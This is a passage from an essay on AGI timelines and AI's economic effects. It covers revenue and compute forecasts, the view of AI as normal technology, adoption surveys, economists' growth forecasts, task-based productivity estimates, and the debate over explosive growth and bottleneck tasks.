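The second row shows that a mild slowdown adds about two years, so Erdil was wrong to say that any slowdown gives a date decades away. His conclusion holds only if growth slows sharply, as it did for internet companies, and that one comparison is weak evidence for choosing 30% over 10%.

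The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people cost, automation could be complete while Nvidia's revenue was still far below today's wage bill, and Erdil's date would be too late. But revenue reflects whether AI's work is useful in a way that test scores don't, since customers rarely keep paying for work they cannot use.

AI companies' revenue has also exceeded the forecasts of people who expected fast progress. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly five times that of a year earlier. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's alone had passed $65 billion by July 2026.

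In a separate argument, Erdil compares the computing power of chips and brains. He assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Davidson used, which gives about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or 1/2,500 of the human total. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy 10²⁶ operations a second, ten times the human total, and he treats this as a natural point for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

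He expects AI to need that much computation because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks evolution has made easy for people are hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require an agent. If the pattern continues, AI will have little or no advantage in speed or cost on the last tasks it learns. But nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computation a brain performs, and an error that large would move the date by years.

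Erdil also saw only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold over the following decade without much growth in the stock of chips. He thinks the need for experiments and real-world data would hold back a loop in which AI improves AI. The doubling that METR later estimated at Anthropic is too far short of tenfold to refute him, but it weakens his expectation that progress would not speed up much until AI had automated a large part of the economy.

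All of this concerns only remote work, and the other 54% of American wages go to jobs that people cannot do from home. Karpathy calls leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI a major concession. Self-driving cars show how long it can take to automate one physical skill. A car drove itself across the Mojave Desert in a 2005 race, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and such taxis still operate only in selected areas. Driving is also a narrow skill with clear rules. No robot on sale can do the range of work that an electrician does, in a different building every week.

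Robots may improve faster once they can draw on general AI models, as Metaculus forecasters imply by giving early dates for AI with robotic skills. But robots have to be built one at a time, whereas a new language model can be available worldwide in a day. A date after 2050 is therefore much easier to defend for the automation of all work than for AGI that does only desk work. This difference may explain part of the gap between survey forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

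### From a capability to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. In his summary of the essay, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) stresses that methods, applications and adoption move on different timescales, and that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades.

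The argument doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. Even if AI made invention instantaneous, firms would still have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to readers adopting their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, since one model provides little evidence about these later steps. They also argued that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself.

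Electrification is the main historical comparison. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* cites Paul David's finding that American factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to use it fully. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor around the flow of work. Most firms that give their staff a chatbot today are probably still at the earlier stage, where they have adopted the new technology but not reorganized work around it.

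New technology can raise demand for what it will later replace. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how American railways at first increased the number of horses, because people and goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses. The increase in radiologists at the Mayo Clinic may be another example. Krugman would give electrification and the computer productivity boom of the 1990s and 2000s equal weight as precedents. The computer boom ended disappointingly early, so a long wait does not guarantee a large or lasting gain.

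If the productivity gains from AI lag by two to four decades, as electrification's did, they would arrive between 2042 and 2062 counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, or between 2055 and 2075 counting from AGI in 2035. Counting from 2035 assumes that the way firms are reorganising today will help little when AGI comes, which seems unlikely.

AI could shorten the chain by building its own applications. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had written an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work alone for long periods. If so, new methods may soon become products much faster, though that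 would not by itself change a hospital's procedures or a regulator's rules.

A stronger reply is that AGI would be a different kind of product. Firms redesigned their factories around the electric motor because a motor could not do a worker's job. An AI that could join a company, read its files and learn as a new employee does might need no redesign. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, makes the related objection that gradual early effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. If this reply is right, the slow adoption of today's systems is weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AGI. But the reply applies only to an AI that learns on the job, which looks like the most distant ability on Karpathy's list.

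### What the adoption figures of 2026 can show

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) draws on the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, six percentage points a year, the share would take about ten years to reach 80%. It may well take less time, because adoption usually speeds up before it levels off.

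Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, in which use spreads before the benefits appear. Other explanations also fit. Competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers, or managers may not know how much of their profit comes from AI.

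Counting users also doesn't show how much they use AI. A survey can count a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites figures from 2024 showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The growth in AI companies' revenue since then suggests that use has become much heavier.

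The surveys therefore make it hard to argue that AI had already transformed most firms by 2026. They give no date for AGI's arrival, and they can't show how quickly firms would adopt a system that needed no supervision.

### Observations by 2030 that would shift the date

The thresholds below are rough judgements based on the figures above.

| What to watch | Favours a date after 2050 | Counts against it |
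|---|---|---|
| Success on Mertens and colleagues' written tasks | Stalls near 80% | Passes 95%, with failures halving in under two years |
| Learning on the job | Agents still need the same instructions repeatedly | Agents improve over months in one job, as employees do |
| Nvidia's yearly revenue | About $1 trillion or less | $4 trillion or more |
| Call centres | AI helps staff, and employment changes little | Most centres run with few or no staff |
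| Physical work | Robots stay on mapped roads and in warehouses | Robots do paid repair work in unfamiliar buildings |
| Firms' operating profits | The share reporting an effect stays near 37% | Most firms report large effects |

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if recent trends continue, and they call this a particularly fast scenario. Call centres are a useful test because Karpathy considers their work unusually easy to automate, since it is digital, repetitive and requires little context. He expects AI to take about 80% of the volume at first while people supervise and handle the rest. If call centres changed little by 2030, it would be hard to believe that AI would quickly transform jobs that are harder to automate.

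A fall in Nvidia's revenue would be harder to interpret, since a financial crash or cheaper chips could cause it without delaying AGI. High scores on written tasks together with flat profits would be evidence that the economic effects will come late, but little evidence against AGI before 2050. The most informative result about AGI itself would be that agents still could not learn on the job after four more years of heavy investment.

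## The case for gradual economic effects

Most economists who have quantified AI's effects expect growth to stay within the range rich countries have seen since the Second World War. The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most useful evidence for this view, because its respondents forecast the economy on the assumption that AI becomes extremely capable. The projections that run to 2075 are less informative about AGI, because they either estimate the effect of generative AI much like today's or don't model AI separately.

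### Growth after rapid AI progress

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average to complete it. They forecast the American economy as they really expected it to develop, and again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

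- Slow: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- Rapid: AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and cuts years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

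A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario is therefore close to AGI, and because it includes robots, it is broader than definitions of AGI that cover only desk work. The scenario describes what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how much regulation, social norms or technical difficulties would delay its use.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

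| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The survey's usual headline figure of "around 4%" growth summarizes the forecasts of the expert groups, while the economists' median was about 3.5%. The United States has grown at these rates before. Its growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the last ten-year period above 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. Every group's median was far below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

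In the rapid scenario, economists also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. In the slow scenario they expect it to fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing, so Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference between the scenarios to AI. At today's population that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They warn that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways too, so the difference doesn't isolate AI's effect.

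The smaller workforce explains part of the modest growth. The fall from 62% to 55% removes about one worker in nine, which lowers annual growth by roughly half a percentage point until 2050. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is that labour productivity, or output per unit of work, will grow by 4% a year, about double the recent rate. Productivity can therefore improve greatly without total output growing much faster than it did in the 1990s.

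The survey does not directly cover the years after 2050, but it implies a lag between the arrival of advanced AI and its effect on growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI exists by 2030, and the growth forecasts are for 15 to 20 years later. If similar AI arrived in 2050 instead and the same lag applied, growth of 3.5% to 5.3% would come in the late 2060s. It could come sooner if firms had spent the intervening decades adapting to weaker systems.

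### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into parts that add up to the total. They first separated the variance within each scenario from the variance between scenarios, using the rapid scenario and a combination of the other two. They then divided each part into the uncertainty that individual forecasters reported and the disagreement between forecasters.

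For growth in 2045 to 2049, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement between economists accounts for 19.7 points, of which 19.4 come from different expectations about growth under the same scenario. The pattern for labor force participation is similar, at 39.7% against 0.2%.

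The share for AI progress is tiny partly because the economists expect AI to affect growth so little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If rapid progress added 27 points, as in explosive growth, the same gap would change the forecast by about 3.5 points, and AI progress could easily have the largest share. The breakdown also caps growth at 10%, which reduces the influence of anyone who forecast much more.

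Another difficulty is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who agree about 2030 can still forecast different growth because they expect very different AI systems in 2045. The breakdown counts this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario bundles several abilities, and that some respondents assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than the text described. They believe this had a limited effect on the results.

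The finding convincingly describes the views of the economists who took part. In February 2026, members of the LEAP panel considered the rapid scenario more likely than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. The finding doesn't settle the dispute between these economists and people who expect explosive growth, because the sample included few such people and the method limits how much their answers count.

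### Small estimates from tasks and cost savings

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives his total as 0.7% over ten years.

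Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used Acemoglu's method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and extended it to 2075. The method multiplies four numbers:

gain in productivity = share of output exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of income from those tasks

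Arnon estimates that 40% of American output comes from work that generative AI could substantially affect. Exposure is highest in office and administrative jobs, where AI could do about three quarters of the tasks, and low in construction, at 9%. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the exposed work, and that current tools save about 25% of its labour cost. With labour's share set at 60%, a round figure for the whole economy, the gain is:

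0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 1.4%

Arnon lets these inputs change over time. Over two decades the affected part of the economy grows from just under 10% of output (0.40 × 0.23) to about 15%, because exposed industries grow faster than others and more tasks become worth automating. The saving in labour costs rises to 40% over the coming decades. With these larger numbers, the gain becomes 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 3.6%, which is close to Arnon's own result for 2075. Arnon projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075 than it would be without AI.

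The table changes the share of output exposed to AI first, then the other inputs. Labour's share stays at 60%.

| Output exposed to AI | Exposed tasks worth automating | Saving in labour costs | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 40% (Arnon) | 23% | 25% | 1.4% |
| 48% (Arnon's broader definition) | 23% | 25% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 23% | 25% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 15% |
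| 100% | 100% | 40% | 24% |

The gain is proportional to each input, so doubling the exposed share doubles the gain. Acemoglu's exposed share of 20% gives a gain of 0.7%, the same as his published total. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5% as long as firms automated less than a quarter of the work and saved a quarter of its cost.

These gains raise productivity only once. Suppose an insurer spends $100 on processing a claim and AI cuts the cost to $75. The insurer's productivity rises that year. The next year a claim still costs $75, so the insurer keeps the benefit but AI adds nothing more to growth. The same is true of the whole economy once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. In Arnon's projection, the extra growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades as opportunities to adopt AI run out. After that, AI still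 adds a little under 0.04 points a year, because it shifts activity towards industries whose productivity was already growing faster.

Even the largest gain in the table, 24%, would raise growth only temporarily. If it were spread over 20 years, it would add about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth until the period ended. To raise growth permanently within this framework, AI would have to keep producing new savings or speed up the discovery of new technology. Arnon leaves out the effect on innovation.

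These estimates are less precise than they look. Acemoglu and Arnon both start from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five bands according to how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu left out the band from 50% to 90%, apparently because he took its score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work. Arnon included it, which accounts for much of the difference between Acemoglu's 20% and Arnon's 40%. The other inputs are also uncertain. The 23% comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, a different technology from language models, and the figure for cost savings is an average of experimental results that range from about 10% to 55%.

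Other economists have used similar evidence and found much larger gains. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks firms adopt AI for and how many of those pay off. That is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. Despite this difference, Aghion and Bunel agree with Acemoglu that the boost is probably temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

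### World projections that leave AI out

International organisations and banks project growth over many decades for purposes such as pension planning and climate policy. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) covers the world to 2100. In its baseline scenario, world growth falls from 2.9% a year now to 2.7% in the early 2030s, 2.1% in the early 2040s and about 1.3% later in the century. Interpolating between these rates gives a world output in 2075 about two and a half times today's.

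Most of the slowdown comes from population. Growth in the number of people aged 15 to 74 now contributes 1.2 percentage points a year to world economic growth, but this contribution turns negative in the early 2080s. Growth in output per person slows less, from about 2% a year to 1.25% by 2050. Climate damage also lowers output, by about 4% in 2050 and nearly 9% in 2100 in the baseline, and by much more in a high-damage scenario.

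This framework has no separate term for AI. Guillemette calculates labour efficiency from a worldwide rate of technical progress, each country's catching up with the United States, climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions, and a leftover trend that fades. He sets technical progress at 1% a year because labour efficiency has grown at roughly that rate in the large advanced economies over the past 30 years. AGI could affect the projection only by changing that rate, so the scenario leaves AGI out and is not a reason to expect that AGI won't matter. Guillemette also cautions that the scenarios illustrate long-run challenges and are not predictions.

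The assumption that technical progress is 1% a year strongly affects the projections. Versions of the scenarios from before 2019 used 1.5%, but the OECD lowered the rate after productivity growth disappointed. That half-point reduction makes the projected economy about 22% smaller by 2075, a difference roughly six times the total effect that Arnon expects from generative AI. If AI raised technical progress from 1% to 2% a year from now on, output in 2075 would be about 63% higher than in the baseline.

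Daly and Gedminas (2022) make a similar forecast in *The Path to 2075*, a Goldman Sachs paper. They project that world economic growth will average 2.8% a year from 2024 to 2029 and then decline gradually, again mostly because population growth falls towards zero. They expect China, India and the United States to be the largest economies in 2075. They single out two risks, climate change and a retreat from globalisation. AI is not among those risks or the paper's four main themes, and the paper was published on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT was released.

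Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% and American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years after its use became widespread, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). The bank included a much smaller effect in its forecasts. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that AI adds 0.1 points to the bank's forecast of American growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, since firms would need time to adopt it. For comparison, Daly and Gedminas found that world growth in the 2010s fell short of the bank's 2011 projections by 0.6 points a year, so an ordinary forecasting error can be larger than the AI effect the bank expects a decade ahead.

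Liu and McKibbin, in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed studies of this type and made their own projections to 2050 with a model of separate industries in many countries. The studies generally project that growth in output per person will keep slowing, for reasons that include ageing populations, weaker investment and slower technological progress. AGI would probably make technology advance faster. The studies' agreement is therefore not independent evidence that AI will have small effects, because their projections partly assume that technology will advance more slowly.

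| Projection | Covers | Main result | Treatment of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists | United States to 2050 | 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | Possible: the rapid scenario comes close and has a 14% chance |
| Arnon | United States to 2075 | Output 3.7% higher than without AI | Excluded in effect by limits on tasks and savings |
| Guillemette | World to 2100 | Growth falls from 2.9% to about 1.3% | Ignored |
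| Daly and Gedminas | World to 2075 | 2.8% a year to 2029, then declining | Ignored |

None of these is a forecast of growth between 2050 and 2075 if AGI arrives around 2050. The OECD and Goldman Sachs forecasts depend mostly on population projections, so they are weak evidence against a forecast of AI-driven growth.

### Whether more capable AI would change the estimates

The main criticism of the task-based estimates is that they assume AI will stay roughly as it is. The ratings of exposed tasks describe what GPT-4, released in 2023, could do with additional software. Several of the cost-saving experiments tested even earlier tools, including the first version of ChatGPT. These inputs go out of date each time AI becomes able to do longer or harder work, and AGI would by definition push the share of exposed desk work towards 100%.

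Arnon can partly answer this, since his inputs rise over time and he says new evidence could change the estimates significantly. But the inputs rise slowly and level off, and he leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on research. Leaving out research matters most for 2075. Automating every task at a 40% saving would make the economy 24% more productive, whereas one extra percentage point of technical progress each year would add 63% to output by that year and keep adding to it afterwards.

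Economists reply that AI's abilities are not the main limit on growth. The survey by Karger and colleagues tests this more fairly than the task-based estimates can, because its rapid scenario includes nearly all the assumptions that critics ask for. Economists most often said they expected modest growth because new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some thought that unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could lower growth.

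Their forecasts of AI use fit this explanation. In 2024 generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35% of American work hours. The median economist expects it to assist with about 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or 62% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Superforecasters expect only 33% in the rapid scenario, yet they forecast faster growth than the economists do. They may expect AI to replace workers, whose hours would then drop out of the measure, or respondents may not have reconciled their answers.

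Demand for human work could hold back growth for longer than slow adoption does. In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service jobs to rise from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050. People may want a human nurse or teacher even when a machine could do the job, and the law may require one. If productivity grew by 1% a year in those jobs and by 8% in all others, the average weighted by employment would be about 4%, which is the economists' forecast for labour productivity growth in that scenario. Productivity in nearly half the economy could therefore be growing at a rate with few precedents in a rich country while the overall rate looked unremarkable.

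Respondents may not have thought all of this through. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored forecasts to the past. An economist who has never seen a rich country grow faster than 5% might also consider 3.5% a bold forecast, even given the robots described in the scenario. The AI experts read the same scenario and forecast 5.3%, although they may be overconfident about their own field.

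Two of the economists' reasons for expecting gradual effects, slow adoption and construction delays, only postpone growth. A lasting preference for human work, or laws that reserve certain jobs for people, could keep growth low indefinitely. The case for gradual effects is therefore much stronger for the 2030s than for the 2060s, when it would depend on people still insisting on human labour they no longer technically need.

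## The case for explosive growth and the objections to it

People who expect explosive growth, in which world output rises by about 30% a year, argue that AGI would remove a limit on the supply of workers. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it cannot produce more adults that way. With AGI, and robots for the physical work, it could build machines that do people's work. Growth would then depend on how cheaply firms could build these machines and on whether some work remained that only people could do.

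### How machine workers could raise growth tenfold

A standard formula for output is

Y = T × L⁰·⁷ × K⁰·³

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and T is the level of technology. If an economy doubles its capital but keeps the same workers, output rises by only 23%, because each worker can use only so many machines. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth going, and the long-run rate depends on population and technology.

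Machines that could replace workers would change this step by step:

1. Firms spend part of their output on machine workers, so L can grow as fast as K.
2. Doubling L and K together doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines. Growth no longer fades.
3. Some machine workers do research and raise T. Every factory can use the same idea at once, so doubling the machines now more than doubles output, and growth speeds up.

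Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated what a machine worker would cost. They assumed that it needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, their best guess for a human brain, which came to about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year even if technology stood still. In their formula, growth falls to a fifth whenever the cost of a machine worker rises tenfold:

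- $1,500 per worker: 150% a year
- $15,000: 30%
- $115,000, which adds an industrial robot at about $100,000: 7%
- $150,000, if a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second: 6%

These rates assume that machines hardly wear out. If firms had to replace 30% of them every year, the economy would need to invest 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow by 30% a year. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu expect computing to become ten to a hundred times cheaper within 10 to 20 years. If AGI arrived in 2055, robots would probably cost much more than the computers that ran them.

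Each gain in technology has taken more research effort than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this and find that growth would still accelerate if doubling all physical inputs, with technology unchanged, raised output by at least 60%. Copying every factory and every machine worker should raise output by 100%. In that case, their estimates imply that the growth rate rises by roughly a quarter each time the stock of machines doubles. Raising growth from 3% to 30% this way alone would take ten doublings, or a thousand times as many machines. Cheap machine workers would therefore have to supply most of the initial jump, and research would push growth higher afterwards.

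### The historical argument and the odds

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this feedback loop has operated before. World output grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. Machine workers would restore the loop, because more output would again produce more labour.

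David Roodman fitted a model to this long history, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson doesn't trust that date unless AI replaces workers, because the model assumes that population still rises with output and has predicted faster growth since 1960 than occurred. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Many economists think growth rose in one step around the Industrial Revolution rather than accelerating smoothly, but they would still have to explain why another step could not follow.

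Davidson gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of more than 10%. He based the first probability on a 2017 survey, Cotra's draft report and his own framework. Replacing his 30% with the 80% chance that the LEAP experts gave to AGI arriving before 2100 would raise the result to more than 27%.

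Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives, by which they mean a chance of 33% to 66%. They examined nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent it:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10% to 33% |
| Shortages of land, energy or other inputs | 10% to 33% |
| Slow automation | 10% to 33% |
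| AI that does not reliably do what people want | 10% to 33% |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10% to 33% |
| Research that becomes too hard | 1% to 10% |
| Demand for human work | 1% to 10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1% to 10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1% to 10% |

If the objections were independent, the midpoints of the ranges would imply only a 24% chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher figure because they expect the objections to be right or wrong together. For example, very capable AI could find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how closely the objections are linked, so the overall figure is largely a matter of judgement. They also acknowledge that they dealt with some objections briefly because they had come to favour the idea of explosive growth.

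### When one task in ten stays human

The central objection to explosive growth is that the work people still have to do would limit how much automation can raise the economy's output. If a person has to do one hour of a ten-hour project, machines that finish the other nine hours instantly let a firm complete at most ten times as many projects with the same staff.

The reasoning depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. Set it at 0.5. Let people keep a share s of all tasks, at a fixed productivity of 1, and let machines reach productivity A on the rest. Output is then

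Y = 1 / ((1 − s)/A + s)

As machines improve, (1 − s)/A shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/s. The table shows output relative to an economy where A is 1.

| Machine productivity (A) | 50% of tasks stay human | 10% stay human | 1% stays human | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |

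With a tenth of tasks left to people, another tenfold improvement in the machines raises output only from 9.2 to 9.9. At this elasticity, the ceiling disappears only when s reaches zero. But the ceiling doesn't limit how fast output can rise before reaching it. At 30% a year, output grows tenfold in just under nine years, so an economy could grow explosively for most of a decade and then hit the ceiling.

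The elasticity matters as much as the share of tasks. If e stands for the elasticity and is below 1, the ceiling is

(1/s)^(e/(1 − e))

This assumes that people who lose their tasks do not move to the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if all of them do, the ceiling rises to

(1/s)^(1/(1 − e))

With 10% of tasks left to people, the two formulas give:

| Elasticity | Ceiling if displaced workers stay idle | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
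|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,150 |
| 0.9 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 or more | None | None |

A small change in the elasticity therefore determines whether AI enlarges the economy a few times over or with no practical limit. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, a value originally from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. If that range applied to tasks and displaced workers stayed idle, the ceiling on the economy's growth would be anywhere from 7-fold to about 5-million-fold.

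Estimates like these also come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody has observed what firms do when one kind of work becomes a thousand times cheaper than another. Firms might redesign products to avoid the expensive human tasks, which would raise the elasticity over time, or they might find that they can't do without those tasks.

### Jones's weak links and the pace of automation

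The share of tasks that humans do need not stay fixed. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied automation in both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, summarises their work as finding that AI that generated ideas could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that the sectors hardest to improve hold growth back. Davidson adds that in their model, faster growth lasts only if machines keep taking over part of the remaining work.

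The formula gives an idea of the pace required. Once machines are extremely productive, output is close to 1/s, so 30% growth requires the human share of tasks to shrink by about 23% every year. If machines instead take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth is slow at first and very fast near the end:

- from 50% human to 49%: output rises by 2%
- from 10% to 9%: by 11%
- from 4% to 3%: by 33%

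Both sides use this pattern in their arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that slow automation would only postpone explosive growth, because removing the last bottlenecks has the largest effect. Charles Jones expects the large gains to come late for the same reason. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even an infinite supply would raise output by only about 2% if nothing else changed.

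Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested this view against American data. They estimate that the productivity of machines on a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. At that pace, machines that took over a task in 2026 would be about four times as productive at it by 2075 as people would have been, a substantial gain but far below the thousandfold advantages in the table. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises their simulations as allowing explosive growth after 75 years, or around 2100. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4% higher by 2040.

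These results depend on how fast AI improves. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which assumes that AI improves at everything it does at the pace of Moore's law, the rapid improvement of computer chips. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and the same model produces both 13% growth and a 75-year wait, so weak links alone do not determine when rapid growth would begin. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

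A lasting ceiling on output requires a task that machines never take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task does too, or when the value of each extra unit of it rises without limit. People could keep some tasks when computing power is finite, simply because automating them costs too much. With unlimited computing power, they would keep work only if an essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price. That condition is demanding, and the paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist without showing that they do.

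### Wages before and after the last task

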